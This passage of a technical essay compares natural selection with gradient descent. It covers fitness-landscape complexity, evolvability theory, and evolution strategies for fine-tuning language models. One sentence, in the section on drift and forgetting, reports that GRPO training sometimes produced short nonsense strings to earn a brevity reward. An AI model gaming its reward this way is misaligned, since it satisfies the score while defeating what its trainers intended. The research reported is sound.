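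Wilke is right about the assumption, and the mathematics in the supplement can be used to show how much depends on it. Suppose that each correct letter multiplies fitness by r everywhere on the landscape, in a population of N. The search then takes polynomial time if c(1 + r^(N−1)/3) is at least 1, where c is the largest fraction of wrong letters the target accepts. With a 1% advantage per letter and a population of 100, the target must accept sequences with 53% of their letters wrong, which is only a little better than drift alone. With a population of 1,000, it need only accept sequences with 0.014% wrong, or less than one letter in a 1,000-letter gene. The difference is due to the drift barrier, since chance overwhelms most of the 1% advantage in the smaller population. But the fitness slope has to cover nearly the whole landscape. If it begins only when fewer than three quarters of the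 letters are wrong, the population must first find it by drift, and the search takes exponential time again.

The charge of tautology seems less fair. Chatterjee and colleagues worked out how near the starting point has to be to the target and how many attempts the search takes. Experimenters could check both by damaging a known gene and counting how often it recovers. But as Wilke points out, Chatterjee and colleagues didn't measure how close together useful sequences are in nature.

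### Uphill paths that are too long

An uphill path doesn't guarantee a quick search either. In *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026) note that a climbing search is well known to fail by getting stuck on a poor local peak. It can also fail, less familiarly, by climbing for an exponentially long time without reaching any peak.

A climb can take more steps than there are genes because a gene can change more than once. Take three genes with two versions each, and suppose that fitness rises along the sequence 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100. Each step changes one gene and improves the design. A population that follows this path visits all eight designs, even though the peak differs from the starting point in a single gene. With 120 genes, a path like this would have about 10³⁶ steps. In this example, the population could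 instead reach 100 in one step by changing the first gene at the outset, and selection that favoured the largest improvement would produce that change.

Kaznatcheev's 2013 paper argues that on some landscapes no method can find a local peak quickly. The argument uses a class of problems called PLS (polynomial local search). A problem is in PLS if there are fast procedures for supplying a starting design, scoring any design, and either finding a better neighbour of a design or reporting that it has none. Solving the problem means finding any local peak. The hardest problems in the class are called PLS-complete. A polynomial-time method for any one of them would yield one for every problem in PLS. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

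Kaznatcheev proved that finding a local peak in the NK model is PLS-complete when K is 2 or more. The proof starts from a puzzle already known to be PLS-complete. The puzzle consists of switches and rules, and each rule is worth points if at least one of its two switches is in the position specified for it. Kaznatcheev turned every switch into a gene and every rule into another gene whose contribution depends on the genes for that rule's two switches, which makes K equal to 2. Once the rule genes are in their better versions, each uphill path in the puzzle corresponds to an uphill path in the landscape.

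If the common belief about PLS is correct, no process that runs in polynomial time, even one that uses sex, drift or a mechanism biologists have yet to discover, can find a local peak on every such landscape. Whether or not that belief is correct, some NK landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path to a local peak takes a number of steps exponential in the number of genes. But when K is 0 or 1, a computer can find even the global optimum in polynomial time.

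Evolutionary search can also be slow on landscapes with a single peak. Kaznatcheev adapted a result about linear programming to show that this is true even of some landscapes that have no reciprocal sign epistasis and a short uphill path to the peak from every design. A population that takes uphill steps at random will almost certainly miss the short path, and the number of steps it needs grows faster than any polynomial in the number of genes. Srivastava and colleagues describe a later construction in which a population with 120 genes would need longer than the age of the universe to reach the peak, even if it took the best available mutation every second.

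These are worst-case results. A proof that evolutionary search is very slow on some landscapes doesn't show that it is slow on typical ones, let alone on those found in nature. Srivastava and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about natural evolution from this work, because nobody knows whether such landscapes are common in nature or occur there at all, and because the models greatly oversimplify how populations evolve.

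One response is to look for features of a landscape that keep uphill paths short. Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons (2019), in *Representing Fitness Landscapes by Valued Constraints to Understand the Complexity of Local Search*, draw a line between any two genes that interact. If genes interact only in pairs, each gene has two versions and the lines form a tree, with no closed loops, then every uphill path is short, with at most 500,500 steps for 1,000 genes. With some loops, paths can be exponentially long, even if no gene interacts with more than three others.

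Kaznatcheev and Volgering go further with a chain of eight-gene blocks, in which each block interacts only with the blocks next to it. From one particular starting design, every uphill path is exponentially long. Yet the interactions are so sparse that a program that has a list of them can compute the best design in polynomial time. The delay therefore comes from having to improve fitness one change at a time, and an engineer who knew the interactions could avoid it.

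As a possible sign of endless climbing in real organisms, Kaznatcheev points to a long-running experiment in which *E. coli* bacteria were still improving after more than 50,000 generations in a constant environment. That fits a very long path, but it also fits an ordinary climb with ever smaller gains, and Richard Lenski, the biologist who ran the experiment, estimated that as few as 100 beneficial mutations had spread in the first 20,000 generations. Kaznatcheev wants biologists to stop assuming that organisms sit at local peaks and to describe them as "adapting to" their surroundings instead of "adapted for" them. Endless climbing is a more basic worry for the middle claim than getting stuck, since a brain that is still climbing isn't yet the best even among its close neighbours.

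### Maps of real landscapes

Biologists can now measure some landscapes directly by building many variants of a gene and testing each one. An early experiment studied five mutations that together make an *E. coli* enzyme much better at resisting an antibiotic. The researchers built all 32 combinations of the mutations to see which of the 120 possible orders work. Resistance rose at every step in only 18 of those orders. Epistasis blocked the other 85% of the direct routes, but a population needs only one open route to acquire all five mutations. Studies of other small landscapes gave similar results, and most landscapes were between smooth and random in ruggedness.

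In 2023 Papkou and colleagues published a far larger map. They measured more than 260,000 versions of the *E. coli* gene for dihydrofolate reductase, an enzyme that an antibiotic attacks, and found 514 peaks. They also found that populations could readily reach high peaks, although the traditional view is that a landscape this rugged should trap most populations on poor ones. A peak's basin is the set of all designs from which some uphill path leads to it, and according to Srivastava and colleagues, the high peaks essentially share one very large basin. A map of the bacterial protein TetR, which controls the activity of other genes, was also both rugged and easy to navigate.

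Large basins are weaker evidence than they appear, because basins overlap. A design can lie in the basins of hundreds of peaks, so membership alone doesn't determine where a population will end up. Even on a completely random landscape with four letters and long sequences, the average peak's basin contains 52.8% of all designs. Li and Zhang, in a 2025 study that the review discusses, found that higher peaks generally have larger basins, but that this alone doesn't make populations likely to reach them. The stronger evidence in Papkou's result is therefore how often populations reached the high peaks.

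Ruggedness is also a poor guide to whether uphill paths connect distant designs. In the NK model with K small and fixed, there are relatively few peaks, but the chance that any uphill path connects two distant designs falls towards zero as the number of genes grows. A few pairs of genes block each other whatever the rest of the genome looks like, which is enough to block every uphill path between distant designs. Adding a slight overall slope towards one design to a random landscape, however, makes that design reachable with high probability, even though the landscape is still rugged.

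Srivastava and colleagues suggest measuring the fitness that populations actually reach. To calculate their score, they divide each peak's fitness by that of the highest peak, average these fractions weighted by how often populations reach each peak, and subtract the result from 1. If half the fish populations in the earlier example end at 102 and half at 101, the score is about 0.005. Half the populations get stuck on the lower of the two peaks, but the average loss is only about half a per cent of the highest fitness.

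Greenbury and colleagues gave a different reason for optimism in 2022. Many mutations change a gene without changing what it makes. For example, large numbers of RNA sequences fold into the same shape, and single mutations connect many of them into a neutral network. A population can drift across this network without losing fitness, and the shapes one mutation away change as it moves. Greenbury and colleagues assigned fitness to traits at random in three biologically realistic models of how genes produce traits, and still usually found a path to the fittest trait along which fitness never fell.

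A later result explains why large neutral networks seldom trap a population for good. A network is a local peak only if its trait is fitter than every trait it borders. If fitness is random, the probability of this is 1 in 11 with ten neighbouring traits and 1 in 1,001 with 1,000. Large networks have many neighbours, so they are seldom local peaks.

Flat regions of the fitness landscape help evolutionary search in Greenbury's RNA models because most shapes are only a few mutations away from any sequence, so a drifting population keeps finding new ones. In Chatterjee's model, flatness makes the search fail because the flat region is vast and the targets take up only a tiny part of the space.

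Populations may not take a path even when one exists. For RNA, the existence of paths predicted fairly well whether populations would take them. In Biomorphs, a model of computer-generated body shapes, paths to the target were plentiful when similar shapes had similar fitness, but very few populations reached it. On average, 68% of the simulated walks ended on a local peak, and the other 32% had not ended after a million steps. Traits that many sequences can produce also appear orders of magnitude sooner than rare ones, and in simulations they sometimes took over the population even though a fitter but rarer trait was available. If the most economical circuits are rare in this sense, they may never appear for selection to act on.

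Large populations are better at keeping small improvements, but they are less likely to move downhill, which is sometimes the only way to a higher peak. In one simulation study, populations of intermediate size often reached a higher first peak than smaller or larger ones. A big enough population can also cross a valley if a few individuals with a harmful mutation survive long enough for a descendant to acquire a second mutation that makes the pair beneficial. Recombination helps populations climb a nearby peak by bringing good mutations together, but then tends to keep them there by breaking up the rare combinations that could lead to a higher one.

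### What billions of years can buy

How much evolution can find in a given time depends on the landscape. This matters because people often cite the time available as a reason to expect evolved designs to be nearly perfect. In Chatterjee's table, the time to find the half-wrong target grows about tenfold for every 16 extra letters. At that rate, the 10¹⁴ generations of bacterial history are enough for a sequence of about 200 letters, and a million times as many would be enough for only about 290. An animal lineage with one generation a year for half a billion years would have enough for about 113. On a smooth landscape, a small fraction of this time would be plenty.

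Since evolution did produce complicated organs, the landscapes that led to them must have had slopes, detours or starting points close to what was needed. Hard searches can also become easier when the kind of solution changes. *The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition* proposes that the origin of complex cells was such a change. It draws an analogy with computer searches whose running time rises with the size of the problem, peaks, and then falls as another type of solution takes over. The analogy is suggestive, but evolution isn't looking for a solution the way those programs are.

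Some theories explain how people make good decisions quickly by supposing that evolution has equipped them with methods that suit their environment. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* argues that this only moves the difficulty from the brain to evolution, because no procedure, random or otherwise, can reliably find such methods for every environment in polynomial time. Evolution has much less to find if it selects for a general ability to solve problems and the brain works out the methods itself.

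The success of evolution is also evidence only about the designs it found. Brains exist, so there was a path to them, but a design that uses half the energy could lie across a fitness valley, where the intermediate designs are less fit, or at the end of an exponentially long series of improvements. Today's animals would look the same whether or not such a design was possible. The argument that evolution has had enough time to find efficient designs is most convincing for features that selection can adjust gradually, such as axon thickness, where each small change brings a small gain. It is much less convincing for a different circuit layout that would help only after a dozen coordinated changes.

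## Selection compared with gradient descent

Natural selection acts on very little information about what made a design succeed. A newborn animal may carry dozens of new mutations, but it survives or dies as a whole, so the outcome doesn't show which mutations helped and which did harm. Backpropagation computes a derivative for every parameter, which shows how a small change in that parameter would affect the network's score. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, estimate that the backward pass, which computes these derivatives, takes twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, which computes the score. Obtaining all the derivatives therefore takes about as much arithmetic as scoring three variants, however many parameters the network has.

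### What can evolve from scores alone

Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, used a mathematical model of evolution to prove that some tasks are out of reach for any search guided only by overall scores. Feldman and Valiant, in *The Learning Power of Evolution*, illustrate the model with gene control. Humans have about 20,000 genes, and each gene's control region sets how much protein the gene makes based on the levels of the other proteins. Evolution must be able to tune rules complex enough for cells to do what they do, but no evolutionary process could keep 20,000 rules working as conditions changed if the rules could be of any kind.

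In the model, an organism faces situations described by n variables, each +1 or −1, such as the presence or absence of n proteins. An ideal function f gives the best response to each situation, also +1 or −1, and the organism's own function r gives its actual response. Its performance is the average of f(x)r(x) over the situations x that it faces. An organism that responds correctly 90% of the time has a performance of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and one that guesses at random averages 0.

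Each generation then goes as follows:

1. The current function r produces a set of mutants. Their number can grow only polynomially with n and 1/ε, where ε is the error that the final design may have.
2. The organism and its mutants each face a limited sample of situations, which gives an estimate of their performance.
3. A mutant counts as beneficial if it beats r by at least a tolerance t, and as neutral if it differs from r by less than t.
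4. If there are beneficial mutants, one of them replaces r, chosen at random according to how often each mutation occurs. Otherwise a neutral one does, and r itself counts as neutral.

A class of functions is evolvable if one scheme of this kind works for every ideal function in the class. From any starting function, the scheme must reach a performance above 1 − ε in a polynomial number of generations, with probability at least 1 − ε. The tolerance t works like the drift barrier, since improvements smaller than t do not affect which mutant survives.

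Valiant proved that monotone conjunctions are evolvable under the uniform distribution, in which every combination of inputs is equally common. A monotone conjunction is a rule such as "respond if proteins 1 and 4 are both present". Mutations add a protein to the rule, remove one or swap one for another, which gives about n² possible mutations when there are n proteins. Suppose proteins 1 and 4 are the right pair and an organism starts with proteins 2 and 3. Its response is wrong in three eighths of situations, so its performance, the fraction right minus the fraction wrong, is 0.25. Swapping protein 2 for protein 1 raises this to 0.5, and swapping protein 3 for protein 4 raises it to 1. Each correct protein improves performance by itself, so selection can reach the right rule one swap at a time.

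Parity functions have no such slope. A parity function is a rule that responds if an odd number of the proteins in some subset are present. Any two different parity functions agree in exactly half of all situations, so every wrong subset has a performance of 0, even if it differs from the right one by a single protein. With 100 proteins there are about 10³⁰ subsets. Other kinds of rule don't help much. The squares of a rule's correlations with all the parity functions add up to 1, so no rule can have a correlation above 0.01 with more than 10,000 of them. Valiant concludes that evolving an arbitrary parity function takes either exponentially many generations or an exponentially large population.

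Yet parity is easy to learn from individual examples. Each example gives one linear equation about which proteins belong to the subset, and a computer can usually solve the equations once it has slightly more than 100 of them. Averaging the examples into one score destroys the information needed to identify the subset.

Vitaly Feldman made the limit exact by proving that evolvability is equivalent to learning from correlational statistical queries. In this kind of learning, the learner proposes a function g and receives an estimate of the average of f(x)g(x), where f is the target function, accurate to within some tolerance. It never sees individual examples. A mutant's performance is also an average of this kind, so the learner can imitate evolution. Conversely, Feldman showed how to construct mutations so that the pattern of survival records the answers to a learner's queries. The construction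 lets mutation be any efficient computer program, so real mutation may well achieve less.

A learner using ordinary statistical queries can also ask for other averages, such as how often protein 7 is absent when the right response is "yes". Feldman and Valiant report that this extra freedom makes no known difference when the distribution of situations is fixed in advance. It matters when one evolutionary scheme has to work for every distribution. Decision lists, which are chains of if–then rules, are not evolvable in this stricter sense. Feldman and Valiant left open whether conjunctions are, and Feldman later proved that they are not. Conjunctions are easy to learn with ordinary statistical queries, because the learner can ask how often each protein is absent when the right response is "yes" and keep those that almost never are.

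Abbe and colleagues proved in 2021 that gradient descent can learn at least as much as a learner using ordinary statistical queries. If gradients are computed precisely enough for the number of examples averaged in each step, a specially constructed network trained this way can simulate any efficient method of learning from examples, including the one that solves parity. Gradient descent loses this advantage with coarser gradients and larger batches. The result concerns what a purpose-built network could learn, and ordinary networks trained by gradient descent still do badly on large parity problems.

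Valiant suggests that evolution gets round this limit by proceeding in stages, each towards a target that the environment and the results of earlier stages have made evolvable. A brain that learns is another way round it, because an animal meets individual cases during its life and can learn rules from them that selection could not have encoded in its genome.

### How a population estimates a gradient

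When a design consists of adjustable numbers, the scores of many mutants together contain information about the slope. Evolution strategies are a family of methods that use this information. Let μ be the current list of d parameters and f(μ) its fitness. A program draws a perturbation v, whose d entries each come from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and scores the variant μ + σv, where σ sets the size of the mutations. The average score of all such variants is

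J(μ) = E[f(μ + σv)]

To see how J changes with μ, write x = μ + σv. The average then weights each f(x) by a density proportional to exp(−|x − μ|²/2σ²), and only this density depends on μ. Its derivative is the density multiplied by (x − μ)/σ², which equals v/σ. Therefore

∇J(μ) = (1/σ) E[v f(μ + σv)]

The program estimates the right-hand side by scoring N variants, multiplying each perturbation by its score and averaging the results. It then moves μ a small step in the direction of the estimate. For example, if there is one parameter, σ is 1, and the variants at +1 and −1 score 12 and 8, the estimate is (12 − 8)/2 = 2, so the program increases the parameter. The method doesn't use the derivative of f, so it still works when f has jumps.

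Strictly, the formula gives the slope of J, a smoothed version of the landscape. A perturbation in d dimensions has a length of about σ√d, which can be large even when σ is small. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under mild conditions, the average update approaches the true gradient as d grows if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. If σ shrinks more slowly, the update grows without limit for some smooth functions.

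Even when the average is right, an estimate from a few variants can be very poor. Take a linear objective with gradient g, and measure each score relative to the parent's. A variant then contributes v(g·v), whose average is exactly g. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, give the total variance of an average of N such contributions as |g|²(d + 1)/N. The estimate's expected squared length is therefore |g|²(1 + (d + 1)/N), of which |g|² comes from the true gradient. Dividing one by the other gives the approximate squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the gradient:

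cos²θ ≈ N/(N + d + 1)

Hoy and colleagues also count the random variation along the gradient itself and get (N + 2)/(N + d + 1), which is almost the same.

For a billion parameters and 30 variants, the squared cosine is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ and the angle is 89.99°, so the step is almost perpendicular to the direction it should take. A million variants raise the squared cosine to about 0.001 but reduce the angle only to 88.2°. Getting within 45° takes about a billion variants, one for each parameter. By this measure, the method looks impractical for large networks.

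### Why the parameter count can matter less than it seems

On a linear landscape, the sideways part of the step does not change fitness. On average the step goes as far along the gradient as an exact one would. Sideways movement lowers fitness only where the landscape curves, so the fitness lost to a bad estimate depends on how many directions are curved and how sharply.

Suppose the error function is quadratic, with gradient g, curvature L in the sharpest direction, and curvatures that sum to C over all directions. If the gradient is estimated from a single random perturbation, the slope makes a step of size η lower the error by η|g|² on average, while curvature raises it by at most ½η²|g|²(C + 2L) on average. The best guaranteed average reduction is |g|²/(2(C + 2L)), at a step size of 1/(C + 2L). With the exact gradient, the guaranteed reduction is |g|²/(2L). By these bounds, the random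 method is slower by a factor of C/L + 2.

The ratio C/L, written k from here on, is one measure of effective dimension, the number of directions in which the error curves appreciably. If the error curves equally in all billion directions, k is a billion. If it curves equally in 50 directions and is flat in the rest, k is 50, and each random step achieves about 1/52 as much as an exact step.

A zeroth-order method is an optimiser that uses only scores, not derivatives. Peng, Tang and Jia (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Smooth Nonconvex Zeroth-Order Optimization*, proved how many scores such methods need to reach a point where the slope is below ε. If the error can fall by at most Δ, gradient descent needs about T = LΔ/ε² gradients. The table gives the corresponding numbers of scores when kT ≤ d, omitting constant and logarithmic factors, and includes an example with d = 10⁹, k = 100 and T =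 1,000.

| Method | Cost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | T gradients | 1,000 |
| Random perturbations, effective dimension k | kT scores | 100,000 |
| Deterministic search, effective dimension k | d × the smaller of T and √(kT) scores | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| Either kind of search, no limit on total curvature | dT scores | 10¹² |

Random perturbations, such as blind mutations, do far better than a methodical search when only a few directions are useful and their location is unknown. A deterministic search tests directions by a rule, and for any rule there is a landscape on which it needs about d scores to find each useful direction. A random perturbation almost always has a small component along every useful direction, so every score contains some information about all of them. But the bounds assume exact scores, which neither animals nor most training runs have, and they concern reaching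 a flat spot, which may be far from the best design.

*Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by looking at a model's answers instead of its parameters. It studies how a training step on one example changes the model's answers on another. The change depends on the angles between a limited number of vectors, and random projections roughly preserve these angles however many dimensions the vectors have. The error therefore depends on the number of perturbations and the number of possible outputs, not on the parameter count.

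The test used a network of 29,624 parameters that recognises handwritten digits. With 125 perturbations, the estimate of how training on a 4 changes the answers for a 9 differed from the exact value by about a third. For a 0 and a 1, which look less alike, the estimate was still markedly wrong. The results broadly support the theory, but the network is about 100,000 times smaller than the language models the theory is meant to explain.

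### Fine-tuning language models with 30 variants

Until recently, researchers applied evolution strategies to networks of a few million parameters at most, often with populations of 10,000 or more. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used the method to fine-tune every parameter of seven pretrained language models with between half a billion and 8 billion parameters. Each update used only 30 variants. The aim was to improve the models at Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

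Qiu and colleagues compared evolution strategies with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method. GRPO has the model write several answers to each problem, then uses backpropagation to make the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Both methods used the same number of scored training answers. Evolution strategies did better on all seven models, raising accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with about 21 for GRPO. On a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, evolution strategies raised accuracy from 10.0% to 60.5%, while GRPO raised it to 32.5%. On the smallest model, evolution strategies reached 14.4% and GRPO reached 0.5%.

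Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on four mathematics and reasoning tasks with two small models, and found GRPO ahead in seven of the eight cases. Both groups tested the same two models on Countdown, so their accuracies can be set side by side:

| Model | Evolution strategies, Qiu and colleagues | Evolution strategies, Abdi and colleagues | GRPO, Qiu and colleagues (best) | GRPO, Abdi and colleagues |
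|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.3% | 53.0% | 14.8% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 16.8% | 15.2% | 14.5% | 37.6% |

The two studies differ mostly in their results for GRPO. Its accuracy is two and a half to four times as high in the later study, while the figures for evolution strategies changed much less. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in implementation, settings or evaluation caused this. Qiu and colleagues tuned GRPO separately for each model, so careless tuning is not an obvious explanation. Still, the lead of evolution strategies disappears with another version of GRPO, so it is weak evidence that they are better. The finding that they come close to GRPO at all, with 30 scores for a billion or more parameters, is more robust and fits the idea of a low effective dimension.

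Neither of these comparisons reports total arithmetic, but Hoy and colleagues estimate it for theirs. They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry questions and reading comprehension, with 200 training examples for each task. After 100 updates per task, evolution strategies beat GRPO by 0.6 to 3.6 points on three of the tasks and trailed by 6.8 points in chemistry, having used 3.7 times as much arithmetic as GRPO. After 300 updates, evolution strategies led on all four tasks by 1.5 to 5.2 points, having used 11 times as much.

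These ratios may be somewhat too high because the estimate counts only one forward pass of the trained model per answer for GRPO, while generating an answer and then training on it normally takes two. Counting the second pass would lower the ratios to about 3 and 9. Either way, evolution strategies needed many more answers. They scored 600,000 answers in 100 updates, while GRPO used about 40,000.

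### Drift and forgetting

Two training methods can reach similar accuracy while changing a model's parameters by very different amounts. Hoy and colleagues trained the same model on the four tasks in sequence and measured how far its parameters had moved from their starting values. After the last task, the distance was 173 with evolution strategies and 1.84 with GRPO.

Chance accounts for nearly all of the larger movement. In a direction that has no effect on the score, the weights that the program gives to the perturbations are random with respect to that direction, so each update adds a little noise. If all directions were like this, the expected squared distance after T updates would be α²Td/N, where α is the step size. With α = 0.00075, N = 30 and d = 4.02 billion, the formula gives a distance of 86.8 after 100 updates, and Hoy and colleagues measured 87.3 after the first task. For all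 400 updates it gives 174, within 1% of the measured value.

Neutral mutations drift through a population for the same reason. GRPO, by contrast, hardly moves in directions that don't affect the score, because the gradient along them is close to zero. In the experiment, about 88% of the parameters barely changed under GRPO, compared with 2–4% under evolution strategies.

Hoy and colleagues also averaged the parameters of the two trained models in various proportions. The resulting models were about as accurate as the originals. The two methods had therefore reached different parts of the same broad region of good solutions, rather than two separate regions.

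However, the plateau is flat only for the skill that the program scores, and drift can damage other skills. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge that was not part of the training, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, scores rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 with GRPO. Forgetting was clearer in a single run with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters. Its Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% as evolution strategies trained it on the three later tasks, but rose slightly with GRPO.

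Abdi and colleagues found the same problem within a single task. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown and tested it on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text. Countdown accuracy stopped improving after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value. By 500 updates the parameters had moved about 1,000 times as far as under GRPO, where HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable.

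Qiu and colleagues had reported a more favourable result when training a model to give short answers. Evolution strategies achieved a given level of brevity with less change to the model's behaviour than GRPO. GRPO also sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols to earn the reward, which evolution strategies never did. The later experiments are consistent with this, since Hoy and colleagues also found slightly less change on the first task they trained. The damage appeared on other tasks and grew with further training. Stopping early limits the damage, and a larger population also helps because the squared distance is inversely proportional to N.

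### Populations of up to a million

Large populations are slow to run because an ordinary evolution strategy has to perturb every weight matrix in the network separately for each variant. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix needs about 16.8 million random numbers per variant, and moving them through a chip's memory takes longer than the arithmetic.

Sarkar and colleagues avoid this with a method called EGGROLL, which builds each perturbation by multiplying a column of 4,096 random numbers by a row of 4,096, so it needs only 8,192 random numbers in total. All the variants can then share the main matrix multiplication, and each adds a correction that takes little compute. For models with billions of parameters, this made training about a hundred times faster at large population sizes, reaching up to 91% of the speed of running the model without training it.

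Each such perturbation is very restricted, but the sum of many is not. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that for a matrix of this size, these perturbations raise the variance of the estimate by only 0.098%. They also found a way to score perturbations with less computation. EGGROLL normally tests each one twice, once added and once subtracted, whereas their version tests it once and compares its score with the average score of the others. In the same running time, this raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 14.1 points for a model with 8 billion parameters and by 7.9 points for one with 14 billion. These gains are relative to EGGROLL, not backpropagation.

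Sarkar and colleagues used the largest populations to train a language model from scratch. They designed a small recurrent network, which reads text one character at a time and carries a memory forward. It uses only 8-bit integers, so it takes little compute to run, and its only nonlinearity comes from clipping numbers that grow too large. They trained it on a single graphics processor with populations from 2 to 1,048,576. With the largest population, the network reached 3.40 bits per byte. This is the average number of bits needed to encode the next byte of text, so lower is better. A transformer, the standard design for language models, reached 3.58 when trained with backpropagation.

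The evolved network did better, but the comparison was uneven. Both networks had six layers of width 256 and saw 16 sequences of text per step, but they differed in architecture, and the transformer used 32-bit numbers. The transformer was also trained with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of the usual Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter and usually works much better. Most importantly, the evolved network took around 180 times as many GPU-hours. Both results are poor by the standards of large language models, which need about one bit per byte or less.

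The experiment shows that evolution strategies can train a kind of network that backpropagation handles badly, because rounding and clipping leave the network without useful derivatives. This matters for efficiency because some of the hardware that uses the least energy may work this way. The experiment also shows that population size strongly affects results when training starts from scratch. A population of 2 did far worse than the large ones on the same data, whereas 30 variants are enough to improve a model that backpropagation has already trained.

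EGGROLL does better in fine-tuning, where Sarkar and colleagues compared it with GRPO using the same hardware and time. On Countdown, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 35% with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO. This is partly because GRPO uses backpropagation, which has to store intermediate results in memory, so a single processor could handle only 64 answers at once, compared with 1,024 for EGGROLL. The models were recurrent networks called RWKV, which leave more memory free for variants than transformers do. On Qwen transformers, the two methods performed about equally well.

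GRPO no longer fitted in memory when the model had 14 billion parameters, but EGGROLL raised that model's score on a 2025 mathematics competition from 7% to 33% in 12 hours on 32 processors. So a method that uses more arithmetic can still finish sooner if it makes better use of the machine. EGGROLL's processors also exchange little data, because each can regenerate the others' perturbations from stored random seeds and needs only their scores.

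### Progress when every offspring is worse

The earliest evolution strategy, from 1965, compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better one, so it could improve only when an offspring beat the parent. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, found that the modern version can improve without this. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on Countdown and on small Sudoku puzzles, using 30 offspring per update and a fixed set of 800 problems. Early in training, many offspring did better than the parent. Later almost none did, yet the parent kept improving. The same happened with another 7-billion-parameter model and with a network of 60,000 parameters trained from scratch to recognise digits.

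Suppose, as an invented example, that the parent solves 70% of the problems and that a mutation of the usual size lowers the score by 12 points on average, because it disturbs so many parameters at once. The 30 offspring then score about 58%, with a standard deviation of 1 point because some mutations happen to point partly uphill and others partly downhill. All 30 therefore score far below the parent.

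The program now averages the mutations, giving positive weight to those that scored above the offspring average and negative weight to those below it. In these experiments the step size α is half of σ. If the differences in score come entirely from the slope, the averaged step goes half as far uphill as an offspring one standard deviation above the average, so the step gains 0.5 points. The sideways parts of the mutations mostly cancel, and their squared length falls to 1/120 of a single mutation's. The loss from curvature is proportional to squared length, so it shrinks from 12 points to 0.1. The parent's score rises to 70.4%.

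This works because perturbations in billions of dimensions all have nearly the same length. The disturbance to the network lowers every variant's score by nearly the same amount, and the remaining differences in score still carry some information about the slope. Dailey and colleagues tested this by trying the same 300 directions at nine sizes. Directions that did relatively well at a small size also tended to do so at a large one, even where every variant was worse than the parent.

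Some smaller mutations do beat the parent, but training made much less progress when Dailey and colleagues reduced σ to a tenth or a quarter of its usual value, because the differences between offspring were too small to stand out from the noise. When they used only the best of the 30 mutations, shrunk to the size of a normal update, the model improved, but clearly less than with the full average.

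Averaging sets evolution strategies apart from selection among asexual organisms. A bacterium whose mutants are all worse can improve its lineage only by crossing a fitness valley, because the next generation must consist of its actual descendants. Sexual populations come closer to averaging. The update in evolution strategies is essentially a covariance between mutations and scores, and biologists use the covariance between a trait and fitness to predict how the trait's average will change. Through recombination, a sexual population can move toward higher fitness even when none of its members is as fit as an individual with the average value of every trait would be. But animals have to live with their mutations, while a computer can discard the damaged offspring after scoring them and keep only the improved parent.

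## Evolving networks, programs and circuits under a cost limit

Evolution strategies adjust a network's parameters but don't choose its design, such as how many layers it has and which units connect to which. Backpropagation can't calculate a gradient for adding a connection, because a connection either exists or it doesn't. Researchers therefore usually use an evolutionary search to propose designs and gradient descent to train the weights of each one. The trained network's score becomes the fitness of its design. This method takes a lot of computation because every fitness score requires a training run.

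### How cost enters the score

Suppose a search has produced three networks. Network A is right 90% of the time and uses 10 units of energy, B is right 91% of the time and uses 20, and C is right 95% of the time and uses 30. None of them beats another on both accuracy and energy.

The simplest way to account for energy use is to subtract a penalty from a design's score for each unit it uses. With a penalty of 0.1 points per unit, C wins with a score of 92, and with a penalty of 0.3 points, A wins with 87. B doesn't win at any penalty, because a penalty low enough for B to beat A is also low enough for C to beat B. A hard cap of 25 units would exclude C and make B the winner, but a design that was as accurate as B and used only 12 units would just tie with it.

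A search can also treat energy as a second objective, scoring it separately and keeping the networks on the Pareto frontier of those it has tried. A, B and C all survive, and an engineer can choose among them later.

### Charging for connections

Brains are modular, meaning that their cells form clusters with many connections inside each cluster and few between clusters. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, used a second objective to test the idea that this happens because connections take energy and material, so selection favours sparse wiring, which tends to be modular.

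The experiment evolved small networks with eight inputs, like a retina with eight pixels. Each network had to report whether certain patterns appeared on both the left half and the right half. Mutation changed the weights and the connections, with no gradient training. In one treatment, selection favoured only correct answers. In the other, it also favoured a low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, but this affected only a quarter of the comparisons between networks. Each treatment had 50 runs, and each run evolved 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations.

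| Result (medians, except for the third row) | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Modularity (excess of connections within clusters over chance) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs that put left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Generations for a perfect network to adapt to a new task (patterns on either side) | 65 | 3 |

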